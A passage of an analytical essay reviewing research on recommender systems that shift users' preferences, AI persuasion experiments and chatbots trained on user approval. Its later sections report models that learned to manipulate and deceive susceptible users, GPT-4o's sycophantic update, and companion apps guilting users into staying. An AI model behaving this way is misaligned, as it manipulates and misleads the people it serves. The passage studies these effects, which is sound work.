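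Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, explains that the protections would apply unless the company's age check had shown that a user was over 18. An adult who declined the check would therefore get the version made for teenagers, which some adults might prefer. A teenager who passed it on her eighteenth birthday could find autoplay on again, though she could turn it off in the settings. People don't become much better at stopping when they turn 18, although there is a case for protecting children more than adults.

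The KIDS Act also poses a greater risk to useful personalisation because, according to LaCasse, it would ban recommender feeds based on profiling for minors. Without autoplay, a viewer only has to tap once per video, but without a good recommender she may miss videos she would never have found on her own. Netflix's experiment with its recommender suggests that this loss would be real. A fifteen-year-old's feed may show her both dieting videos and an excellent astronomy channel, and a ban on profiling would take away both. A narrower rule could let the company recommend more astronomy when she asks for it, but forbid it to treat the time she spent on dieting videos as a request for more.

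## Whether recommender systems change the people who use them

The Commission's complaint about TikTok's "rabbit hole" could describe two things. The feed may show a fifteen-year-old more dieting videos because she tends to watch them, or seeing so many may make her more interested in dieting videos and lead her to watch more.

The second possibility is relevant to the third premise, that these systems are better than people at capturing attention. Advertisers have always tried to create wants as well as serve them, but no advertiser could try something different on each customer every few seconds and record what worked. Stuart Russell worried that software could use this advantage to change people so that their clicks are easier to predict. That would be a preference shift, a change in what a user wants caused by what the system showed them.

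### When changing the user pays

As a made-up example, suppose a video app shows Maria one video today and one tomorrow. She has a 0.5 chance of watching a video about astronomy and a 0.4 chance of watching one about a feud between two celebrities. But if the app shows her the feud video today, she gets drawn into the story, and her chance of watching another feud video tomorrow rises to 0.8. Showing her an astronomy video has no such effect.

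| Plan | Expected views today | Expected views tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy, then astronomy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Astronomy, then feud | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Feud, then astronomy | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Feud, then feud | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A system rewarded only for the next view picks astronomy on both days and gets one view in total, on average. If it is rewarded for views across both days, it picks the feud twice and averages 1.2. That means 0.1 fewer views today, on average, but showing Maria the feud today makes her more likely to watch tomorrow.

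Engineers often discount future engagement by multiplying tomorrow's reward by a number γ between 0 and 1. The feud then wins if

0.4 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ

which is true whenever γ is more than one third. A system that optimises only the next click has a γ of 0, so by design it has no reason to sacrifice a view today. Engineers usually train systems with a higher γ by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn the most reward over time.

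A short-sighted system can still change Maria by accident. If her chance of watching the feud had been 0.55 at the start, the system would have shown it to her because she was more likely to watch it that day than astronomy, and her tastes would still have shifted. Looking ahead can even protect her. Suppose the app could show her a live broadcast about the feud today. She has a 0.55 chance of watching it, but seeing it in her feed would annoy her so much that she would have only a 0.2 chance of watching anything tomorrow. The short-sighted system would show it anyway, for an expected total of 0.75 views over the two days, while the far-sighted one would show astronomy on both days, for an expected total of 1.

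The arithmetic is also the same whether the change is good or bad. If the feud were the first episode of a slow but excellent drama, the far-sighted system would be doing what a friend with good taste does. Whether the change wrongs Maria depends on how the system brings it about and whether she would endorse it.

### The simulation studies

Between 2020 and 2022, three groups of researchers tested this reasoning on simulated users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether short-sightedness is a reliable safeguard. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for an algorithm changing the data it will later receive. For example, a news recommender could become more accurate by changing its readers' interests, or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hardest to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" if the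 software behaves as though it did not exist. Training on the next click is supposed to hide the incentive to change readers or drive them away.

Researchers found that software agents can learn to give up an immediate reward for a later one, even when they are rewarded only for the current round. In one test, agents played a game in which one move earned half a point more in the current round but lost a full point in the next. Agents trained only on the current round took the quick gain, as intended. The researchers then trained many agents side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. These agents often learned to give up the quick gain, although nobody had changed what they were rewarded for. Agents that happened to give it up had higher scores when the researchers chose which to copy.

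In a toy simulation of a news site, the same kind of selection made readers' interests drift faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built in some drift by assuming that showing people an article always raises their interest in its topic. Selection added to this drift, but only among recommenders that were already more than 60% accurate. The researchers also tried moving each learner between copies of the environment so that it couldn't benefit from the effects of its own earlier actions. This worked in the game but not on the news site.

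The experiment is relevant to real companies because they also select among versions of their recommender systems. A ranking model may be trained only to predict the next click, but the company tests new versions for weeks or months and may keep the one with the best retention. A version that happens to make users easier to retain has an advantage in such a test. This selection is probably much weaker than in the simulation, since a company can compare only a few versions over a few months.

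Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommender systems trained to look ahead. They say a system exploits user tampering if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations could not affect what users want. A system that changes what users want therefore meets the definition only if its choices depend on that effect.

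In the simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans favor their own side more, a simplified version of what some studies of social media had found.

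The software learned a three-stage strategy. It first worked out which side a user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it collected clicks from these users, who had become more firmly left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not try to polarise centrists, because it could not gain anything by doing so.

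A much cruder rule earned about as many clicks by recommending articles at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the software kept learning to tamper even though a safer policy was nearly as good. The result is also somewhat reassuring, since a company that wanted to avoid tampering would have lost few clicks.

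The third simulation estimated the cost to users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated people who gradually come to prefer what they expect the system to offer. They also made people with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards those tastes. (Micah Carroll later also led the work on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.)

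| Recommender | Engagement | Value of the same choices by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimises the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Optimises the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Optimises the long run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-run system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but what its users chose had no value when judged by their original tastes. The short-sighted system shifted tastes in the same direction, though less. Judging by original tastes is harsh because people's tastes are supposed to develop, so Carroll and colleagues also compared each system with how tastes would have drifted under random recommendations. The long-run system again did worse than the short-sighted one.

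Adding the penalty fixed most of this in the simulation, but it also reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

In all three studies, the researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users change. This was a reasonable way to test whether ordinary learning methods would exploit such rules, and the methods did. It can't show that real people follow the rules, and real people can do things the simulated ones could not, such as deliberately ignoring recommendations. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which the system would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

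Companies also seem to have adopted long-run training more slowly than these researchers feared. Kasirzadeh and Evans reported that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to use reinforcement learning, but De Pasquale and colleagues wrote in 2026 that recommenders based on it remain largely experimental and are not widely deployed. Both accounts could be right if large companies use the method for particular tasks, but a typical feed is probably closer to the short-sighted system than to the long-run one. Training chatbots on their users' ratings may create a similar incentive.

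### Experiments on real feeds

A field experiment can't easily show whether a system has an incentive to change people, but it can show whether people change. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to move a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranking to a chronological feed. Over three months, these users' time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The switch also changed how much political and untrustworthy content they saw.

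Their political attitudes and level of polarisation did not detectably change. Two related experiments on Facebook reduced reshared posts and posts from politically like-minded sources. Neither changed attitudes, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Andrew Guess.

These results count against the idea that ranking has large, quick effects on politics. But almost everyone in the chronological group had already used the algorithmic feed for years, and removing it for three months might not undo its earlier effects.

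Gauthier and colleagues could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off, because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They randomly assigned American users to one or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among the roughly one quarter who had used the chronological feed beforehand, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, about 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

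Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on opinions. Neither switching it on nor switching it off significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

The accounts that people follow may explain why switching the algorithm on had an effect but switching it off did not. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and demoted news organisations. People who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. Gauthier and colleagues calculated that, if these people had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than if they had never left it. If Facebook's algorithm had also changed whom people followed before 2020, switching it off that year would have been too late to reveal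 its effects.

This is a good explanation but not the only possible one. People who choose a chronological feed may respond to an algorithm differently from people who accept the default. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics left the results much the same, but it can't rule out differences in personality. The change in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

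The result does not show user tampering. A feed that optimised only the next click could have had the same effect if conservative and activist posts got more clicks. Evidence of tampering would have to show that X's software promoted these posts because they made users more valuable later.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested the effect of posts that express partisan animosity. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed and reordered it within about three seconds. A language model scored political posts on eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved any post that expressed at least four of them.

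In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed a ten-day experiment, with no changes for the first three days. One treatment group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, and the other saw 23% more. Piccardi and colleagues then asked participants how warmly they felt towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Seeing fewer hostile posts made their ratings 2.1 degrees warmer, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder.

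Each of these effects was only about two points on a 100-point scale, measured the day after the experiment ended, though the researchers compare it to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The 95% confidence interval for the first effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared in the survey afterwards.

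About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience on X. This makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also suggests that a feed can influence people's feelings without their noticing, which matters for definitions of manipulation that require secrecy.

The study gives little sign that X gains by making people hostile. In the 2024 preprint, the researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, and hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts. The Decoder reported that people with calmer feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts, so removing hostility may reduce engagement, though the effect appears small. The hostility could also be a by-product of a system that promotes political posts in general.

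### The bedtime reminder that kept people up

A week-long campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows that a small intervention can have lasting effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform had asked 28 celebrities to record clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, it raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until each user had received one clip.

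The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group. Only 18% of these users received a clip, against 2% of the control group, but during the campaign they spent 14.75% more time on the app at night and 2.18% more overall. After the campaign, their overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and their night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. Because it rarely showed them any, it didn't collect the viewing data that would have corrected the estimate. The campaign made it show some, these users watched them, and the software raised its estimate. This explanation doesn't require the users' tastes to have changed.

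Several findings fit this explanation. After the campaign, the app recommended fewer videos about books and cars and more about games, anime and sport, which were popular with people who liked celebrity videos. Live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not affect, gained no viewers. The campaign also had no effect on people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m.

However, the researchers did not observe the software updating, and the changes in people's feeds look too small to explain the effect on their nights. Games went from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity videos made up about 2.04% instead of 2.03%. People also watched a larger share of what the app recommended in almost every category. This could mean that the app had become better at choosing videos within each category, or that the clips had made people keener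 on the app. The late nights might also have caused the changes in recommendations, if people watch different things late at night.

The experiment is strong evidence that a brief campaign can change how long people use an app, but weaker evidence about why. It didn't measure welfare, so viewers may have welcomed some of the extra viewing, though probably not all of it at that hour. The result should also worry regulators who want platforms to add breaks. If a company delivers a break as a video in the feed, viewers may treat it as just another video, and the software may learn from their response.

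### Time, content and attitudes

The experiments show that how long people stay on a feed and what they see there can change separately from what they think or want. Yet people arguing about feeds often use evidence about time spent or content seen to support claims about what users think or want.

| Change to the feed | Time or activity | Content seen | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm off, Facebook and Instagram (Guess and colleagues) | Fell | Changed | No detectable change |
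| Algorithm on, X (Gauthier and colleagues) | Rose | More conservative, less news | Opinions on issues moved, polarisation did not |
| Fewer hostile posts, X (Piccardi and colleagues) | Little or no change | Changed | Slightly warmer towards the other party |
| Bedtime clips, Chinese platform (Luo and colleagues) | Rose | Changed slightly | Not measured |

Facebook users spent a fifth less time on the service without changing their political views, while X users felt warmer toward their political opponents but used the platform about as much as before. A company can therefore be very good at keeping people on an app, which is enough to sell advertising, without being good at changing their minds. Even evidence about feelings may not show a lasting change. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues found that ranked tweets made readers angrier, but it measured their reactions to tweets they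 had just read.

Political attitudes are also different from wants. Participants in these experiments were not asked before and after what they would like to watch or how they would like to spend their evenings, so none of the experiments measured the kind of change that Russell worried about. The closest evidence comes from the accounts that X users chose to follow and the share of recommended videos that people watched on the Chinese platform.

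Both could reflect discovery instead of change. A conservative who follows an activist she first saw in her feed may have found someone she already agreed with. If Maria starts watching astronomy videos every night, the app may have matched an interest she already had or created a new one, and her viewing history alone may not show which. Researchers could survey users about their interests before they join a platform and again a year later, but they would also need a comparison group with a different feed, since people's interests change anyway.

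### What short experiments can miss

Some effects may be too slow for an experiment to detect. If a feed cooled people's feelings towards the other party by half a degree a year, the total after ten years would be five degrees, more than twice the effect of hiding hostile posts on X. A three-month experiment would have to detect an eighth of a degree, but the margin of error in the study that hid those posts was about two degrees in each direction. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X feed experiment's researchers works, suggests that party loyalties may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

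Experiments on individual users also leave everyone else's feed unchanged. If Maria gets a chronological feed but her friends don't, they still share posts the algorithm showed them, and she hears about those posts at work. Politicians and publishers keep writing posts to suit the algorithm, and an experiment on one user in a thousand can't show what would happen if they stopped.

The control group may change too. A recommender learns from all its users, so what it learns from the treatment group can affect what it shows the control group. Luo and colleagues point out that this would make their estimates too low.

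Experiments that remove the whole platform avoid some of these problems, because people no longer see posts from the accounts the algorithm led them to follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. A similar study during the 2020 election found fewer net votes for Trump among people who left, but the result did not meet the researchers' own significance threshold. Such experiments also remove friends' news, groups and advertisements, so they provide little evidence about ranking in particular.

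These are good reasons not to treat a null result as proof that feeds are harmless, but they aren't evidence that feeds have large effects. An effect an experiment couldn't detect might be large, small or zero. Someone who believes in a large, slow effect still needs other evidence for it, and has to separate that effect from everything else that changed in the same decade. If every null result is taken as a sign that the effect is slow, no result could count against the theory.

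Extrapolating from a short experiment that did find an effect is just as risky. If hostile posts cooled people's feelings by another 2.5 degrees every week, the drop after a year would be 130 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The effect must level off, and it may well fade as people get used to the posts or stop reading them.

Platforms could do much to settle whether recommender systems change their users. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed for years, and a company with such a group could survey that group and its other users about their interests and opinions. It could also assign new users to different feeds on the day they join, before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow. To measure effects that spread between people, it could change the feed for whole towns or schools at once and compare them with others. That would be harder to arrange, and it would need a large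 sample because people in the same town tend to change together for reasons unrelated to the feed.

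## Whether AI persuades and holds people better than people do

The third premise depends on whether software influences people better than a person could. The experiments on feeds can't show this, because they compared one ranking with another. Researchers have compared software with people most carefully in studies of persuasion, because they can give a chatbot and a human the same task and the same kind of audience.

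### Debates and quizzes against ordinary people

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 participants each debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 in short online debates. Some opponents received demographic information about the participant. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, with a margin of error from about 56% to 72%. This figure measures how often GPT-4 moved people further than a human opponent did, not how many people changed their minds.

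*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the same study, reports that GPT-4's lead was smaller without the personal information and may have been chance (p = 0.31). That comparison doesn't establish that the information made the difference. The researchers divided their participants among 12 conditions, and a clear result in one condition and an unclear result in another don't show that the two conditions differ.

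When a chatbot persuades better than ordinary participants do, the reason may be that the participants aren't trying very hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, therefore paid their human persuaders for results. In their experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A fifth of them worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either a paid human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

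| Quiz taker's partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude therefore raised accuracy more than the humans did when it argued for the right answer, and lowered it about twice as much when it argued for a wrong one, though quiz takers still got most of those questions right.

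On the first question of the quiz, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, but this lead shrank by about one point per question, which leaves roughly 4 points by the tenth. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). Rejecting a human's wrong answer had no such effect. In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, the model was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, although it was better at misleading people.

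Other studies have also differed on whether AI or people are more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context, such as the topic discussed.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes chatbots persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and asked them before and after to rate their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. On average, the chatbots moved people 9.4 points further than a control group moved. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

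Personal information made arguments only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring arguments to the individual, which raised the effect by 0.43 points on average and never by more than one point. Their sample was far larger than the one in the GPT-4 debates, so their result is the better guide. It is less informative about feeds, because a feed uses personal data to choose among a vast number of posts, not to reword a single argument.

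Instructions and training mattered more than computing power. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.6 points to the shift it produced. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently.

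One of the training methods works much like a feed. The researchers had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn, used a second model to predict how far each would change the person's mind, and sent the reply with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of the openly available models they tested by 2.3 points. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was much smaller for models that large companies had already trained extensively.

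### Against debating champions and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then tested several newer models against people with proven skill at persuasion. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 typed conversations without being told whether their partner was human. Three of the experiments covered ten British policy questions, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

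The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other persuaders had qualified through a tournament of 1,154 online workers. Another 19 were professional canvassers, who had typically each held about 10,000 such conversations. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a non-political chat.

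| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best of the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

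The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies to match the debaters', it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

A real chatbot has no such handicap, so its advantage in typed conversation is real. But typing suits software better than people. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, much slower than people talk, and canvassers are used to working in person. The experiments did not test speech. They also did not test persuaders whom the audience already knew and trusted, so a friend who types slowly may still be more persuasive than a well-informed stranger.

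In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. This is stronger evidence of persuasion than a survey answer because people gave up real money, although only a little.

Most of the change in attitudes faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

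### Facts, true and false

If chatbots persuade people mainly by giving them relevant facts, their influence looks more like rational persuasion than manipulation. Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Liu and colleagues cite research in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, including the theory that the moon landings were faked. Stafford reports in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* that Gordon Pennycook, one of the psychologists who did that research, says people usually enjoy the experience.

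This defence works only if the facts are true, and often they weren't. In the 2025 study, fact-checking software rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. But telling the most persuasive version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would get nearly 30% of its claims wrong.

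False claims did not seem to be more persuasive than true ones. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instructed a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims. That is better than a model being trained into making false claims because they persuade, but people who believe the errors are still misinformed. In the 2026 experiments, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied.

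Thirty-seven claims in a 14-minute conversation is about one every 23 seconds. Nobody can check claims at that rate, and even if all of them were true, a person might be persuaded by the number of claims without weighing any of them. On Sunstein's definition, whether this is manipulation depends on whether the conversation leaves enough room for deliberation. A chatbot that gave three good reasons and then waited would be easier to defend, but it would probably be less persuasive, so a campaign has little reason to choose it.

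Language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, as they did in a 2026 study that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite.

### Reach times effect

The researchers in these experiments paid people to take part. In the 2025 study, participants earned their fee after two exchanges but averaged seven, so some people will continue a political conversation without extra pay. But they had come for the money, and outside a survey somebody first has to get people to start the conversation.

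A message's total influence is roughly the number of people it reaches multiplied by its average effect on each person. Ben Tappin, who worked on both Hackenburg studies, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that research has concentrated too much on the average effect.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude's persuasiveness with that of a video and campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, a conversation with Claude about university fees for undocumented immigrants raised support by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher did equally well. In the second experiment, a newer version of Claude was no more persuasive than ordinary 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements.

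They also bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot, and one version offered $1 for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw that version, 73 wrote at least two messages. For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked experts how well a video from their experiment would work as a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median expert expected the advertisement to have 14% of the effect the video had in the survey, and the lowest estimate was 1%.

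Suppose a campaign puts each kind of message in front of a million people:

| | Invitation to chat | Video, lowest estimate | Video, median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who receive the message | 8,800 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Lasting effect (percentage points) | 5 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| People persuaded | 440 | 500 | 7,000 |

To match the median estimate for the video, the chatbot would have to persuade about four in five of the people who talked to it. The table also favors the chatbot by assuming that a conversation works as well on someone scrolling through Facebook as on a paid participant.

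Which method is cheaper also depends on which of the two estimates is used. Chen and colleagues put the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with a video, but they used the lowest expert estimate of the video's effect, reasoning that experts tend to be overconfident. With the median estimate, the video would cost about $7 per voter persuaded.

Their chatbot may have been less persuasive than it could have been. It followed advice about building rapport and wrote a median of 258 words in the whole conversation, fewer than the 2026 models wrote in a single reply. A chatbot that gave many facts might well persuade the people who talk to it more than a campaign video would, but it would still have trouble getting people to start a conversation.

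A company whose chatbot people already use can reach them without buying advertisements. If the chatbot has 100 million users and shifts the views of one in a thousand, it has persuaded 100,000 people. A small effect per person can therefore matter on a popular chatbot or feed.

These findings don't apply directly to attention, because the experiments measured how 14 minutes of conversation changed people's opinions, while a platform's main task is to get people to spend those 14 minutes. Long messages packed with evidence are good at changing minds but may be bad at keeping people on an app.

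### Training on users' approval

There is less evidence about holding people's attention than about persuading them, and hardly any of it compares software with humans. Much of it concerns what happens when developers train chatbots on users' reactions.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to earn approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive susceptible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else.

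A made-up example shows why this can happen:

| What the chatbot does | Approval from ordinary users | Approval from susceptible users | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 60% | 60% | 60.0% |
| Manipulates everyone | 20% | 95% | 21.5% |
| Manipulates only the susceptible 2% | 60% | 95% | 60.7% |

Most people dislike being manipulated, so manipulating everyone is a bad strategy. But manipulating only the few who respond well earns slightly more approval than honesty does, so training reinforces it. The company would see its average rating rise by less than one point, and a tester who wasn't susceptible would find nothing wrong. However, as in the simulations of feeds, the researchers decided how the users would respond.

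On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as single-mindedly pursuing people's approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

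OpenAI said it had given too much weight to immediate thumbs-up signals, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). A thumbs-up, like viewing time on a feed, is a proxy for what people want. People may approve of a flattering answer when they read it but not want a chatbot that always flatters them.

Sceptics can fairly cite this episode as evidence that the problem limits itself. Users complained, and OpenAI reversed the change within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Developers also have reason to worry about harming users' mental health and about the lawsuits that may follow.

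But this update flattered so many people so obviously that it was easy to notice. Complaints would be a much weaker safeguard against a chatbot that manipulated one user in fifty, especially if those users liked it. Ordinary flattery also remains common. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, in one comparison, leading models affirmed users' feelings and judgements about 45% more often than people did in similar situations. This is one of the few direct comparisons with humans, but it doesn't establish that flattery keeps people talking for longer.

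### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and many earn more when people stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what happens when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye.

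On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. These replies included hints that the user was leaving too soon, pleas to stay, and descriptions of physically holding the user back. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no such replies.

The researchers then tested these replies on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. All five manipulative farewells kept people longer, and the most effective was the hook "before you go, I want to say one more thing". On average, people who received it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages, compared with 16 seconds and 0.2 messages after a neutral farewell.

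People seem to have stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In a second experiment, the hook made people more curious but did not raise how much they expected to enjoy continuing. Some of the other replies kept people typing by making them angry. Among a sample of participants who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

A goodbye is an explicit request to stop, so a reply designed to override it is manipulative by one of the clearest tests. It also makes stopping harder than continuing. The study doesn't establish that the companies intended this, since a chatbot may have learned clingy replies from the human conversation it imitates, but a company has less excuse if it knows about these replies and keeps them.

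The direct effect on time is small. In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye 12% to 23% of the time. Even at the highest rate and with the most effective message, replies like these would add only about seven seconds to the average conversation, though this is a rough estimate because the figures come from different apps. The average also obscures the effect on the people who matter most, because longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and a lonely person may say goodbye to the same companion every night.

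Companies might avoid these tactics if they drove users away. In a final experiment, people who read an exchange with a needy or physically controlling chatbot were more inclined to stop using the app, but people who read the hook were not. The hook, which had held people longest, therefore had no detectable downside for the company, at least among participants who only imagined using the app.

### Attachment over several weeks

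To study use over a longer period, OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal. People who used the chatbot for longer each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less with other people.

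This is weaker evidence than readers might expect from a trial, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation but let participants decide how long to use it. Long conversations may make people lonely, or people who are already lonely may talk for longer. If both were true, the chatbot would be holding the people who already had the least to draw them away from it.

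*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tests the effect of design more directly. The researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and asked people each week how sad they felt when the conversation ended. Over a month, this sadness grew in every group, by about two points a week on average, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. The quality of the relationship declined over the same period.

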